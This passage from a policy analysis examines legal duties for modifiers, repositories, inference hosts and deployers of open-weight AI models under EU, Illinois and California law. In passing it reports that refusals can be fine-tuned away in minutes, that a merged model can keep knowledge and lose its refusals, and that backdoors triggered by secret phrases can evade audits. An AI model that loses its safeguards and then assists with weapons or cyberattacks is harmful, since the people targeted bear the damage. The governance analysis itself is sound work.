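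This exception could matter more than the threshold, because companies often sell derivatives under their own names, as Cursor does with Composer 2, which is based on Kimi. If branding alone is enough to make a company a provider, Cursor could owe a provider's duties however little computation it used. If branding is not enough and Cursor stayed below the threshold, Moonshot may remain responsible for a product it does not sell and cannot withdraw. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

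### Adding a risk check to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a check of the modification's possible effects. They first consider two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until the modifier's tests showed otherwise. That fits the Act's focus on risk, but many small organisations could not carry out the tests. The other would treat small fine-tunes as insubstantial by default, which is easy to apply but ignores the damage a small one can do.

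In their hybrid, a modifier that exceeds the threshold normally becomes a provider. A modifier below it must still carry out a "consequence scan", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. It comes from a standard engineering technique that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the scan reveals a major new risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little computation it used.

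In Hacker and Holweg's examples, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data usually passes the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech does not. In another example, a company trains a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. Hacker and Holweg argue that a scan would have revealed this risk because the reports contained personal data. The scan also covers changes that leave the weights unchanged. Letting a model search an ordinary company archive would pass, but letting it search a nuclear regulator's files probably would not.

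The hybrid is better than computation alone at catching small but obviously dangerous modifications. It is weaker at catching accidental ones. Discharge letters look harmless, so a reviewer who considers only the data and the purpose would probably approve the hospital's fine-tune even if it had weakened the model's refusals. To find out, the hospital would have to put the same dangerous requests to the original and modified models and compare the answers. Hacker and Holweg want modifiers to test adapted models in their intended setting, but testing how well a model summarises letters would not reveal that it now helps with ransomware.

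Open weights make such comparisons easy, and Hacker and Holweg would also use the results to decide who was at fault. If the original model behaves properly under standard tests and the modified one does not, the modification is probably to blame. This works for the false accusation, but it would clear the original developer in almost every case where someone removed the safeguards. In such a case, the original model refuses to give help with a weapon and the modified model provides it, but the dangerous knowledge may have come entirely from the original training.

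Becoming a provider may also do little to prevent the harm the scan found. Unless the risk is systemic, the new duties mainly concern documentation and copyright, and summarizing the training data, for example, would not stop the model from accusing the professor.

Hacker and Holweg support another rule, from the Commission's consultation draft, meant to stop companies from dividing a training run between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The second company has used less than a third of the first company's computation, but the total exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The draft would have made the second company a provider because its work took the total past the threshold.

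### Regulating original developers first

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for governments to deal with modification. They can regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. They can require original developers to reduce the risks that modification creates. Or they can issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies, without passing new regulation for modifiers.

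The researchers, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, want governments to publish guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and to include modification risks in any rules for original developers. They also want governments to monitor modifiers and be ready to impose narrow duties on them if they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They would start with original developers partly because those developers generally have more resources, and partly because modifiers are so numerous and varied, from individuals to large corporations, that a single set of rules would suit few of them.

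This order makes most sense for closed models. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data and refuse a job. Williams and colleagues suggest, among other measures, that original developers limit which modifications people can make, but an open-weight developer cannot do that after release.

With open weights, modifiers are therefore much more likely to meet the condition that Williams and colleagues set for direct duties. They also warn that if rules cover only original developers, a regulator may be unable to step in when those developers' measures fail. Under such rules, a regulator that found a dangerous derivative of a published model could give orders only to the original developer, which no longer controls the copies.

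### The clause that Illinois dropped

Illinois came close to addressing modified models explicitly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, contained a clause about who counts as a "frontier developer". The original developer would not count when an unaffiliated person created a modified version of its model, while the modifier would count if it met the definition's requirements for that version.

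Two days later, Edly-Allen filed another amendment, published by the Illinois General Assembly, that deleted the clause. The amendment includes no explanation. Both chambers passed the bill without the clause, and the governor signed the Act on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The first part of the clause probably meant that the original developer would not be responsible for the derivative. Read literally, though, it could have freed the developer from all its duties as soon as any outsider modified the model. For a popular open-weight model, that might happen on the day of release.

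Without the clause, it is unclear whether someone who modifies a model counts as a frontier developer. The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model using more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Hardly any modifiers will qualify if only their own computation counts, but if the original run counts too, a person who fine-tunes a large enough model for an hour could become a frontier developer. The first reading fits the definition better, and the legislature would probably have stated the second plainly if it had intended it.

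Under the Act, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of one of its own existing models. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each can set its own test.

### Four modified models

The table applies each approach to four cases. In the first, the hospital fine-tunes a model, leaves its safeguards intact and uses it only in-house. In the second, a start-up fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations, accidentally weakens its refusals and publishes it. In the third, a hobbyist merges two published models. In the fourth, an anonymous user removes a model's safeguards and uploads it to help criminals. The Illinois column uses the narrower reading, in which only the modifier's own computation counts.

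| Case | EU one-third rule | Hacker and Holweg's hybrid | Williams and colleagues' preference | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's benign fine-tune | No duties as a model provider | None, if the scan finds no major risk | Voluntary guidance | None |
| Start-up's accidental loss of safeguards | None, unless its branding makes it a provider | Provider, but only if it tests for the loss | Guidance for the start-up; stronger safeguards from the original developer | None |
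| Hobbyist's merge | Unclear | Provider, if the scan finds a major risk | Guidance, with narrow duties if merging proves dangerous | Probably none |
| Anonymous malicious release | None below the threshold | Provider in law, but hard to find | Original developer prepares for it before release | None |

All four approaches rightly place few duties on the hospital. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that only modestly fine-tunes a model remains responsible for the AI system it builds but does not become the provider of a new model. If the hospital turned its letter-summarising model into a safety component of a medical device, it could owe the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, which will apply to such products from August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Those duties concern what the hospital uses the model for,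 which matters more to patients than how much it fine-tunes the model.

A duty on the modifier could help most in the start-up's case. The start-up wants a safe product, can be identified and contacted, and can fix the problem before it publishes. But the one-third rule gives it no reason to look for the problem, and the hybrid works only if the scan includes the right test. If modifiers read it, guidance to repeat a standard set of dangerous requests after every fine-tune might prevent more accidents than either rule.

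The merge exposes a gap in the one-third rule. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computation, so the hobbyist would seem to have no duties. Yet the guidelines' estimate of a merged model's total computation includes the training of all the weights that went into it. For two models like the one in the example, the total would be about 1.26 × 10^25 operations, above the systemic-risk threshold. If the second model's training also counted as part of the modification, a hobbyist with a laptop could have the same duties as a leading AI company. That would be absurd, but treating every merge as trivial would also be wrong. One of the original models might contain extensive chemistry knowledge and refuse dangerous requests, while the other contains little and refuses nothing. The merged model could have the knowledge without the refusals, and a consequence scan would have no new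 training data to examine.

An assurance duty would not stop the anonymous uploader, who already knows that the model is dangerous and wants it to be, so a ban suits this case better than a duty to test. Williams and colleagues mention a planned British offence covering AI models that people have optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The EU has a new ban on AI systems that make such material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and Mayer Brown gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for providers to comply. Neither the offence nor the ban depends on how much computation a modifier used. However, the EU ban covers "systems", and EU law generally treats a model as only one component of a system, so someone who uploads only weights might argue that the ban does not apply.

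### Numbers, anonymity and missing information

A duty on modifiers could cover only derivatives of models that are dangerous without their safeguards. This limit would address the most common objection to regulating modifiers, which is that there are too many of them for any authority to examine. The 40 modified versions of GLM-5.3 would be a manageable number to check, and most of them were compressed copies that would need only a brief comparison with the original. The number will grow, and it leaves out versions that people share elsewhere or keep to themselves, but a regulator would still need to look at only a tiny fraction of all modified models.

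A stronger objection is that modifiers can be anonymous. A rule that only identifiable modifiers obey adds costs for hospitals and start-ups while the most dangerous people ignore it. In the EU, an unpaid volunteer may not be covered at all, because the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. This is a good reason to keep compliance cheap, but it does not justify exempting companies such as Cursor, which have customers and can afford to test what they sell.

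Modifiers also lack information that only the original developer has, and Williams and colleagues warn that without it they may be unable to identify or reduce the risks of their own changes. Access to the weights solves part of this problem, since a modifier can run any test on both the original and the derivative. But it will not know which tests matter if it does not know what the developer removed or tried to suppress. For example, a research institute that trained a filtered model on a large collection of infectious disease papers might restore knowledge without realising that the developer had left it out.

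The original developer could prevent this with little effort by publishing a description of what it filtered out, which safeguards it trained into the model and which tests show whether they still work. But the EU AI Act's open-source exemption frees qualifying developers from having to document their models for the companies that build on them.

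## Duties on repositories, inference hosts and deployers

Someone who modifies an open-weight model usually learns about it from its page on a repository. If that page does not list what the original developer filtered out, the modifier has nowhere obvious to look. Repositories could require more complete pages. They are also easier to regulate than modifiers, who may be anonymous. The best-known repositories are companies with addresses and assets, and so are most of the firms that rent out large models or build products on them.

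Repositories, inference hosts and deployers control different things. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the software developer Dries Buytaert, observes that the provider of a closed model controls the weights, access and updates, while open weights can split that control between several organisations. One company may also have more than one role. Partnership on AI lists GitHub as a site that shares model components, Civitai as one that lets people run models, and Hugging Face as both. When Hugging Face only stores a file, it learns little about how people use it. When it runs the model for a visitor, it can monitor requests much as an app developer can. A law that imposed the same duties on all "platforms" would therefore be too strict for storing models or too lenient for running them.

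### What a repository can check

A repository can vouch for simple facts about a file, such as its hash, its upload date and the account that uploaded it. It can also scan the file for malicious code and refuse an upload whose page names no parent model or licence. Software can do all this for every upload, so the cost per file is small.

Judging whether a model is dangerous takes far more work. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2.5 million model records on Hugging Face would take one employee about 240 working years, and ten minutes is not enough to test a model. A repository could realistically promise to test a small number of models, act on credible complaints and publish figures on what it removed.

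A repository can also gate a model by making people apply before they can download it. Gating creates a record of who received the file and lets the developer refuse applicants, but an approved applicant can still pass the file to anyone. The burden falls on legitimate users. In *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, requests for access were the most common topic in the category of access and licensing, with 85 mentions. Questions about what a licence allowed came up only five times.

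The EU's Digital Services Act, which probably covers model repositories such as Hugging Face, requires hosting services to accept notices about illegal content and to give reasons when they remove content. It also bars governments from ordering them to monitor everything they store. The AI Act adds little, because its duties for distributors apply to high-risk AI systems, not to files of weights.

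### How use restrictions disappear

Developers rely on licences to carry their restrictions to later users. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how well this works. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face and reconstructed 1,033,781 links between parent models and derivatives. They then used a program to search the licence texts for bans on harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. On 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, the program found 91% of the restrictive ones, and 96% of those it flagged were restrictive.

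The team started with 1,916 original models that had such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten rounds of modification. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 rounds. If R(h) is the share left after h rounds, then roughly:

R(h) ≈ 0.5^(h / 1.31)

On this curve, about 59% of derivatives still show a restriction after one round, 35% after two and 20% after three.

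Xu and colleagues also measured how often a reader could work out from the public record which restrictions applied. This was possible for 38% of direct derivatives. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth rounds, then fell to 26% after six and 9% after seven. They define the "governance horizon" as the point at which the share drops to 20% or less, which is seven rounds.

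The result for direct derivatives matters more than the seven-round figure, because few people download models that far from the original and far more use direct derivatives. The method may also overstate the confusion. Xu and colleagues counted a licence as known only if it restricted harmful uses or appeared on a list of permissive licences, so a model with a clear non-commercial licence could have counted as unknown. They also point out that a restriction may still be legally binding after it has disappeared from the page.

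Licence terms carry over better between ordinary software packages than between a model and its fine-tuned versions. In the main collection of Python packages, licence restrictiveness fell by almost half at the first step away from a strictly licensed package, then levelled off. A Python package lists the packages it needs in machine-readable form, but a fine-tuned model contains its parent's abilities whether or not anyone names the parent.

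### Why more labels may not help

Xu and colleagues simulated two rules that a repository could impose on models with no usable licence information. Under an inheritance rule, the model takes the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, every such model must have definite terms, and the repository treats it as restricted if no ancestor supplies any. The table shows the average governance horizon, in rounds of modification, at different levels of enforcement.

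| Share of unlabelled models the rule reaches | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

Inheritance has almost no effect until enforcement is nearly complete, because many model families have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Mandatory declaration works sooner, partly because the simulation counts a model as settled once it has a label, even if the label is a default that nobody checked.

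Wrong labels are already common. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences across Hugging Face and GitHub and found that in 91,067 of 232,270 chains, somebody had put a definite licence on something made from material of unknown status. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports an audit by Jewitt and colleagues in which 95.8% of models labelled "permissive" lacked the licence text that those licences require.

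Licence terms can become unclear without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, researchers published speech models for Central Kurdish that they had fine-tuned from F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code has a permissive licence, but the weights are for non-commercial use only. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that the Kurdish models' pages do not explain which terms came from the F5-TTS weights and which from the audiobooks used in training. Users therefore have to work out for themselves what the terms allow.

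A repository could fix part of this with little effort by displaying the parent model's licence next to the derivative's, as *Don't Trust the Label* recommends. This would expose contradictions without requiring the repository to decide who is right, but it would not help where the uploader hides the parent.

### Model cards and the proposed safety card

A model card is the information page published with a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 stated a licence. Safety information appeared on 376 cards, but only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy.

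The researchers measured safety content by searching for broad lists of keywords. The word "capabilities" counts towards information security, for instance, so a card that only promotes what a model can do may be counted as covering security. The true amount of safety information is therefore probably lower than reported. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. The amount of safety content depended mainly on the company, with Meta and Google mentioning safety more often than Alibaba's Qwen team.

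Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. Its main parts cover:

- the model's ancestry, including any other model that generated its training data or judged its answers
- how the developer trained its safeguards, and whether people or another AI model gave the feedback
- how the model responds to direct, reworded and role-play requests for harmful help, and to gradual pressure over a long conversation
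- how someone could remove the safeguards, and how much time and effort that took in testing
- known failures, and anything the developer did not test.

The card also states that its findings apply only to one release and that anyone who modifies the model should repeat the tests and update or replace the card. This would have helped the start-up that accidentally weakened its model's refusals, because the card lists the test it needed to run. Careful developers could fill in a card with little work, since they should already have most of the answers.

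A completed card is only the developer's own claim. Chae and colleagues make numerical test results optional because they think a model's history reveals more than its scores. That seems a mistake for the part on removing safeguards, where an insurer or hospital would want to know how many dollars and hours the attack takes. The card identifies a model by name and version, and adding a hash would tie it to one file. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and repository checks to discourage selective reporting. A repository could at least refuse to promote a model whose card is blank.

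### California's duty to revoke a licence

California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942 of 2024, requires large developers to put "latent" labels in the images, video and audio their systems generate. People cannot see these labels, but software can detect them. In 2025, a second bill, AB 853, extended the Act to large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*).

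Two of the Act's provisions, as they stood after AB 853, directly affect open weights. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the labelling function. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, a site that offers generative systems' code or weights for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required labels.

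A developer can meet the revocation duty only if it can take a licence back, which an open-source licence normally prevents. Chae and colleagues describe the rights in such licences as perpetual and irrevocable. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample, covered 223 of the 500 models. A developer that published an image model under Apache 2.0 would have granted every user permanent permission, but would also have a legal duty to withdraw that permission from some of them.

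Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this permanence lets people build on software without fear that the original developer will change its mind. A small company that had spent a year adapting a model would not want to lose its rights because of a dispute about labelling code.

A developer could avoid the conflict by writing its own licence, with a clause that ends the user's rights if they disable the labels. But a developer that bans certain modifications might lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that allows free modification. Revocation may also achieve little, because the developer would first have to find out that a user had disabled the labels. Chae and colleagues note that model weights may not qualify for copyright, in which case someone who ignored the revocation might infringe nothing.

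The duty on download sites is more practical, because a site can stop offering a file whatever the licence says. The word "knowingly" limits the work required, since the site does not have to test every image model it stores. But it also gives the site a reason not to check, so a good complaints process matters. A technical difficulty is that the code that adds a label may be in the program around the model rather than in the weights, in which case a user can delete it without changing the weights.

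Cease and colleagues expected California's legislators to propose further amendments in 2026 to address technical feasibility and privacy. Open-source organisations have won an exemption from a related law, California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which required operating system providers to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps. According to Slater, the organisations objected that volunteer projects may have no user accounts. Legislators revised the rules so that they no longer cover anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach.

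The same exception would remove the conflict in the Transparency Act, but it would also exempt a wealthy company that published an image model under Apache 2.0. A narrower exception would relieve open developers only of the revocation duty. Any model they publish would still have to label its output, and download sites would still have to remove versions they know do not label theirs.

### What an inference host can add

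An inference host can provide much of the assurance that is lost when a developer publishes its weights. It can publish the hash of the weights file it runs for customers and add filters that customers cannot remove. An auditor could also continuously monitor a hosted copy of Kimi K3, as Brundage and colleagues want for closed models.

A large host can probably afford the direct cost. An audit at the most basic level costs up to $600,000, which is at most $60 per customer for a host with 10,000 customers. The loss of privacy may be a bigger problem. Many organisations choose open weights to keep sensitive data away from outside companies, and a host that stores every request for a year creates a new target for thieves. The host could keep full logs only for accounts that trigger a warning, or delete them after a short time. Identity checks could also depend on the risk. Someone summarising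 news articles might need only an email address, while someone using a strong hacking model would have to prove who they are.

Two companies may share these powers, as Microsoft and Fireworks do for K3. If Fireworks detects an attack but only Microsoft knows who the customer is, a duty on either company alone could fail. Their contract should specify who investigates, who closes the account and who informs the authorities.

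### Export controls on hosted access

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosts are an obvious chokepoint. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models itself.

The same order would work less well for a published model. Microsoft and Fireworks would have the same difficulty checking nationality as Anthropic and might switch K3 off for everybody. Moonshot could keep selling access from China, and anyone with enough hardware could keep running their own copy. American customers might lose more than the foreign users the order was meant to stop. It is also debatable whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

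*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, rather than to centrifuges. It argues that governments should concentrate on hardware, because chips are physical and inspectors can count and check them. Hardware controls could restrict a group that needs a data centre to run K3, but not one that runs a small model on laptops. The paper also asks for safeguards, including public logs and independent audits, against governments using chip controls for censorship.

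### What a deployer controls

The deployer decides what a mistake by the model can damage. A model that drafts letters for a person to approve can do much less harm than the same model with permission to send payments. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives an extreme example of deployer control. A government that runs gpt-oss on classified computers with no outside connection needs no relationship with OpenAI and has no usage policy to negotiate.

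A deployer can offer evidence about one installation. It can record the model's hash, list the data and tools the model can reach, test it on realistic tasks and show that staff can switch it off. This evidence is narrow, but it describes the use that affects people, and it may matter to an insurer. How much a deployer should spend on testing depends on what the model is permitted to do. A bank that lets a model move money should pay for attempts to trick it into doing so, but a library that uses one to sort book reviews does not need such tests.

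Checking the licence adds to a deployer's work. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, advises them to look for limits on commercial use, forbidden purposes, caps on volume, branding requirements, and bans on using the model's output to train a competitor. A deployer that downloads a derivative may have to make the same checks on the parent model, and the public record usually will not provide the answers.

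### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act's strictest rules on use apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in medical devices. Duties for listed uses like recruitment begin in December 2027, before those for medical devices.

If a company builds a recruitment tool on an open-weight model and puts it into service under its own name, the Act treats the company as both the system's provider and its deployer. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, record events automatically and design the tool so that people can oversee it. An employer that buys the finished tool has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell workers it is using it.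 If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. Public bodies, and companies that assess credit or set prices for life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's rights.

A high-risk system built on open weights is still subject to these rules. The company has to explain how its tool works and how accurate it is, even if the original developer had no duty to give it any documentation. The company could test the weights itself, but that would provide only part of the missing information.

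For most listed uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, and nobody independent does so unless a regulator investigates or a customer demands an audit. Medical devices are different because many already need approval from an outside body.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, proposed a much blunter duty on deployers. Their investigation examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, used Chinese open-weight models. It began in April with letters to companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

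The chairs made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want systematic evaluations of Chinese models, a standard for where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models and other components in a product).

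The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. It warns that models are harder to trace than equipment, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Xu and colleagues' results support this and also show how hard the ban would be to obey. A contractor may have no record of the original model if its software supplier used someone else's derivative. Without a reliable bill of materials, a ban would mostly catch companies that are honest about what they use.

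The ban would also depend on a model's nationality, not on test results. Senator Tom Cotton defended this approach in a July letter asking for a ban on Chinese models for government agencies and their contractors. As quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he wrote that backdoors may be hidden in the weights and that "auditing produces limited assurances". He is right that auditing is limited, because a test can miss behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. That is a good reason to keep untrusted models away from power-grid controls, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using one to summarise public documents on an isolated computer. Hugging Face's staff relied on a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused to help.

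The ban does not cover some of the danger the chairs describe. They cite breaches of South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers do not follow procurement rules, so the ban might protect contractors from a model that is faulty or acts against their interests, but not from someone else's use of that model.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, but leave deployers free to choose between them. The bill would work best if the government published test results rather than general warnings.

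### Mirrors, private copies, volume and over-removal

Removing a model from a repository makes it harder to get, although a determined attacker will find another copy. Critics of intermediary duties argue that people can go elsewhere. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that users can share weights by other means after a site removes them, and the French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator. Removal still affects people who would have found the model through a search or a list of popular downloads, and companies are unlikely to build products on a file from an unknown source. The effect is greatest for models as large as K3, which few people can run without a host.

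Private copies are a stronger objection because no repository or host can see them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that closing access to open-weight models moves the problem to places that are harder to observe. Strict rules for hosts could have the same effect if they led cautious but legitimate customers to buy their own machines. This is a reason to favor duties that most customers would hardly notice, such as recording which model version is running, and to require identity checks only for dangerous models.

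The volume of files is less of an obstacle than it appears, because a repository could start with its most popular models. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) reports that a fraction of Hugging Face's repositories account for most of the activity. Checking each of the 500 most popular models for ten minutes would take one person about two weeks. Models that are popular or score well still need that check. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues studied 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that 789 high performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard were less accountable about risks. Starting with popular models would miss a dangerous derivative that only a few criminals download, so the repository would also need to act on reports.

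Over-removal is the hardest problem, because a repository that faces fines for leaving up a harmful model, but no penalty for deleting a useful one, will delete too much. Repositories would probably remove models with weaker safeguards first, including those that security teams need. The US government's power is also limited. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, argued in comments to NTIA (CDT (2024)) that officials may need to tailor measures on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

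Chae and colleagues would reserve removal and similar sanctions for models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. This protects most useful models but allows some harm before the repository acts, which is unacceptable for a model made to produce child abuse images. The repository should act against that kind of model on its stated purpose alone. For a general model with its refusals removed, it could start by gating the file and asking the uploader what it is for. Before deleting anything, it could give the uploader reasons and a chance to appeal.

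## The case for placing no duty on anyone

A duty can do harm, for example if a repository deletes useful models because it fears a fine. Tests also cost money, identity checks reduce privacy, and the people most likely to misuse a model will ignore both. Some supporters of open weights conclude that the law should impose no duties on them, or at least wait for better evidence before adding any.

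### Exemptions and gaps

Published weights can escape every duty by design or by accident. The EU's exemption of qualifying open-source developers from documentation duties is deliberate.

Leaving a gap by accident is different from deciding to place no duty on anyone. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights. The model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the company does not have to evaluate its dangers. Someone then removes the model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this can take a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, so the modifier stays far below the one-third threshold. The modifier also uses a pseudonym and may live outside the EU. The repository has no general duty to search for such files, and someone who runs the model for private purposes has no duties under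 the AI Act either.

No one is required to test this derivative, but no legislature decided that models without safeguards should go untested. Lawmakers set a computing threshold to exempt weaker models, and they probably gave little thought to whether someone else could remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon. There is a good argument for exempting a university's translation model, but it does not justify exempting this derivative.

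### Most releases add little risk

The main argument for exemption is that a duty is justified only if it can prevent harm that would not have happened without the release. Most releases add little to what people can already do with search engines, ordinary software and earlier models, so most need no duty.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to make this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then asks how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They did not call the six wrong, but concluded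 that none of them alone established that open models had increased the danger to society.

The team worked through two cases and reached different results. In the first, attackers use AI to find flaws in software. They already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual input until it breaks, and defenders could use AI to find the same flaws first. The team knew of no malicious user who had automated this work with an open model, and judged the added risk low.

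The second case was sexual images of people who had not consented to them. Photoshop and face-swapping programs had existed for years, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Even so, the team found that open models added considerable risk, because a user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned model with people who have no technical skill.

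The low rating for software flaws depended partly on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox make that assumption harder to accept, although they show skill at writing attacks rather than finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating all cyber threats as a single category.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows a release adds little until somebody has compared it with what already exists. A glance at the model's size and purpose is usually enough, but a model that may be better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model has to be tested. The argument that a release adds little therefore excuses most models from a full evaluation, but not the most capable ones.

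Kapoor and colleagues call the division of responsibility between developers and users unclear, but they don't recommend leaving everyone free of responsibility. They ask developers to disclose which safety practices they follow and which they leave to others. They also say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

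### How small risks accumulate

The answer also depends on what the analyst counts as already available. If the comparison is with the best model already published, each release raises the starting point for the next. Suppose a regulator exempts any release that increases the risk of some harm by no more than 5%, and twenty developers in turn publish models that each increase it by exactly that much. If R(0) is the risk at the start and R(n) is the risk after n releases:

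R(n) = R(0) × 1.05^n

R(20) ≈ 2.65 × R(0)

Every release qualified for the exemption, but the risk more than doubled. Each developer could also truthfully say that holding back its own model would have made little difference.

The 5% figure is invented, but OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, taking some comfort from the fact that another open-weight model was already at or near its level in biology. Twenty releases could also happen quickly. Between June and November 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai alone published GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro.

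A regulator could compare each release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with its latest rival. This would show the total increase in risk, but it would create a problem of fairness, because the developer whose model crosses the limit may have added no more risk than each of the nineteen before it. Better defences might also reduce the risk even as models improve, for example if software companies repaired most of the flaws that models can find. The regulator would therefore have to reassess the risk periodically and tell developers in advance how much more the limit allowed.

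### Public scrutiny in place of an audit

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. The letter started with 25 signatories, according to Fortune (2026), and had 235 by 2 August, when Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) described it as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits. The later list includes Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

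The letter's case relies on a comparison with open-source software. When anyone can examine a model, many teams can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Unlike a commissioned auditor, the public is not limited to one team or bound by a deadline, and it does not depend on the developer for a fee.

The comparison with open-source software fails once somebody finds a flaw. A flaw in a web server mostly endangers the people who run the server, so they have a good reason to install the fix. A model that gives useful help with a cyberattack endangers people other than its user. A user who wants that help will keep the old file, so public scrutiny can reveal the problem without correcting it.

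Scrutiny of weights also misses part of what an auditor would examine. Kapoor and colleagues point out that published weights do not show where the training data came from or how the model has affected people. Without the data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model saw their test questions during training, so they may not be able to trust the results. The same researchers cite a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones. But those companies chose what to disclose, and another developer could publish only its weights.

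Open release gives assessors access to the model, but assurance also needs a standard to assess against and consequences for failing to meet it. The protections proposed in the letter would be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for harm to be demonstrated is less risky with a closed model, because the operator can withdraw it afterwards.

The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that people cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights and should avoid premature restrictions. That position is compatible with a duty to test. The signatories even list rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness, so they would need some further reason to object to an evaluation before release.

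### Publishing weights and running a service

A company that publishes weights acts once, whereas a company that runs a model acts every time a customer sends a request. The first company is rather like the publisher of a chemistry textbook, whose readers are responsible for what they do with it. Since the developer cannot see what people ask their own copies, it would be unreasonable to require it to watch every user or close a criminal's account.

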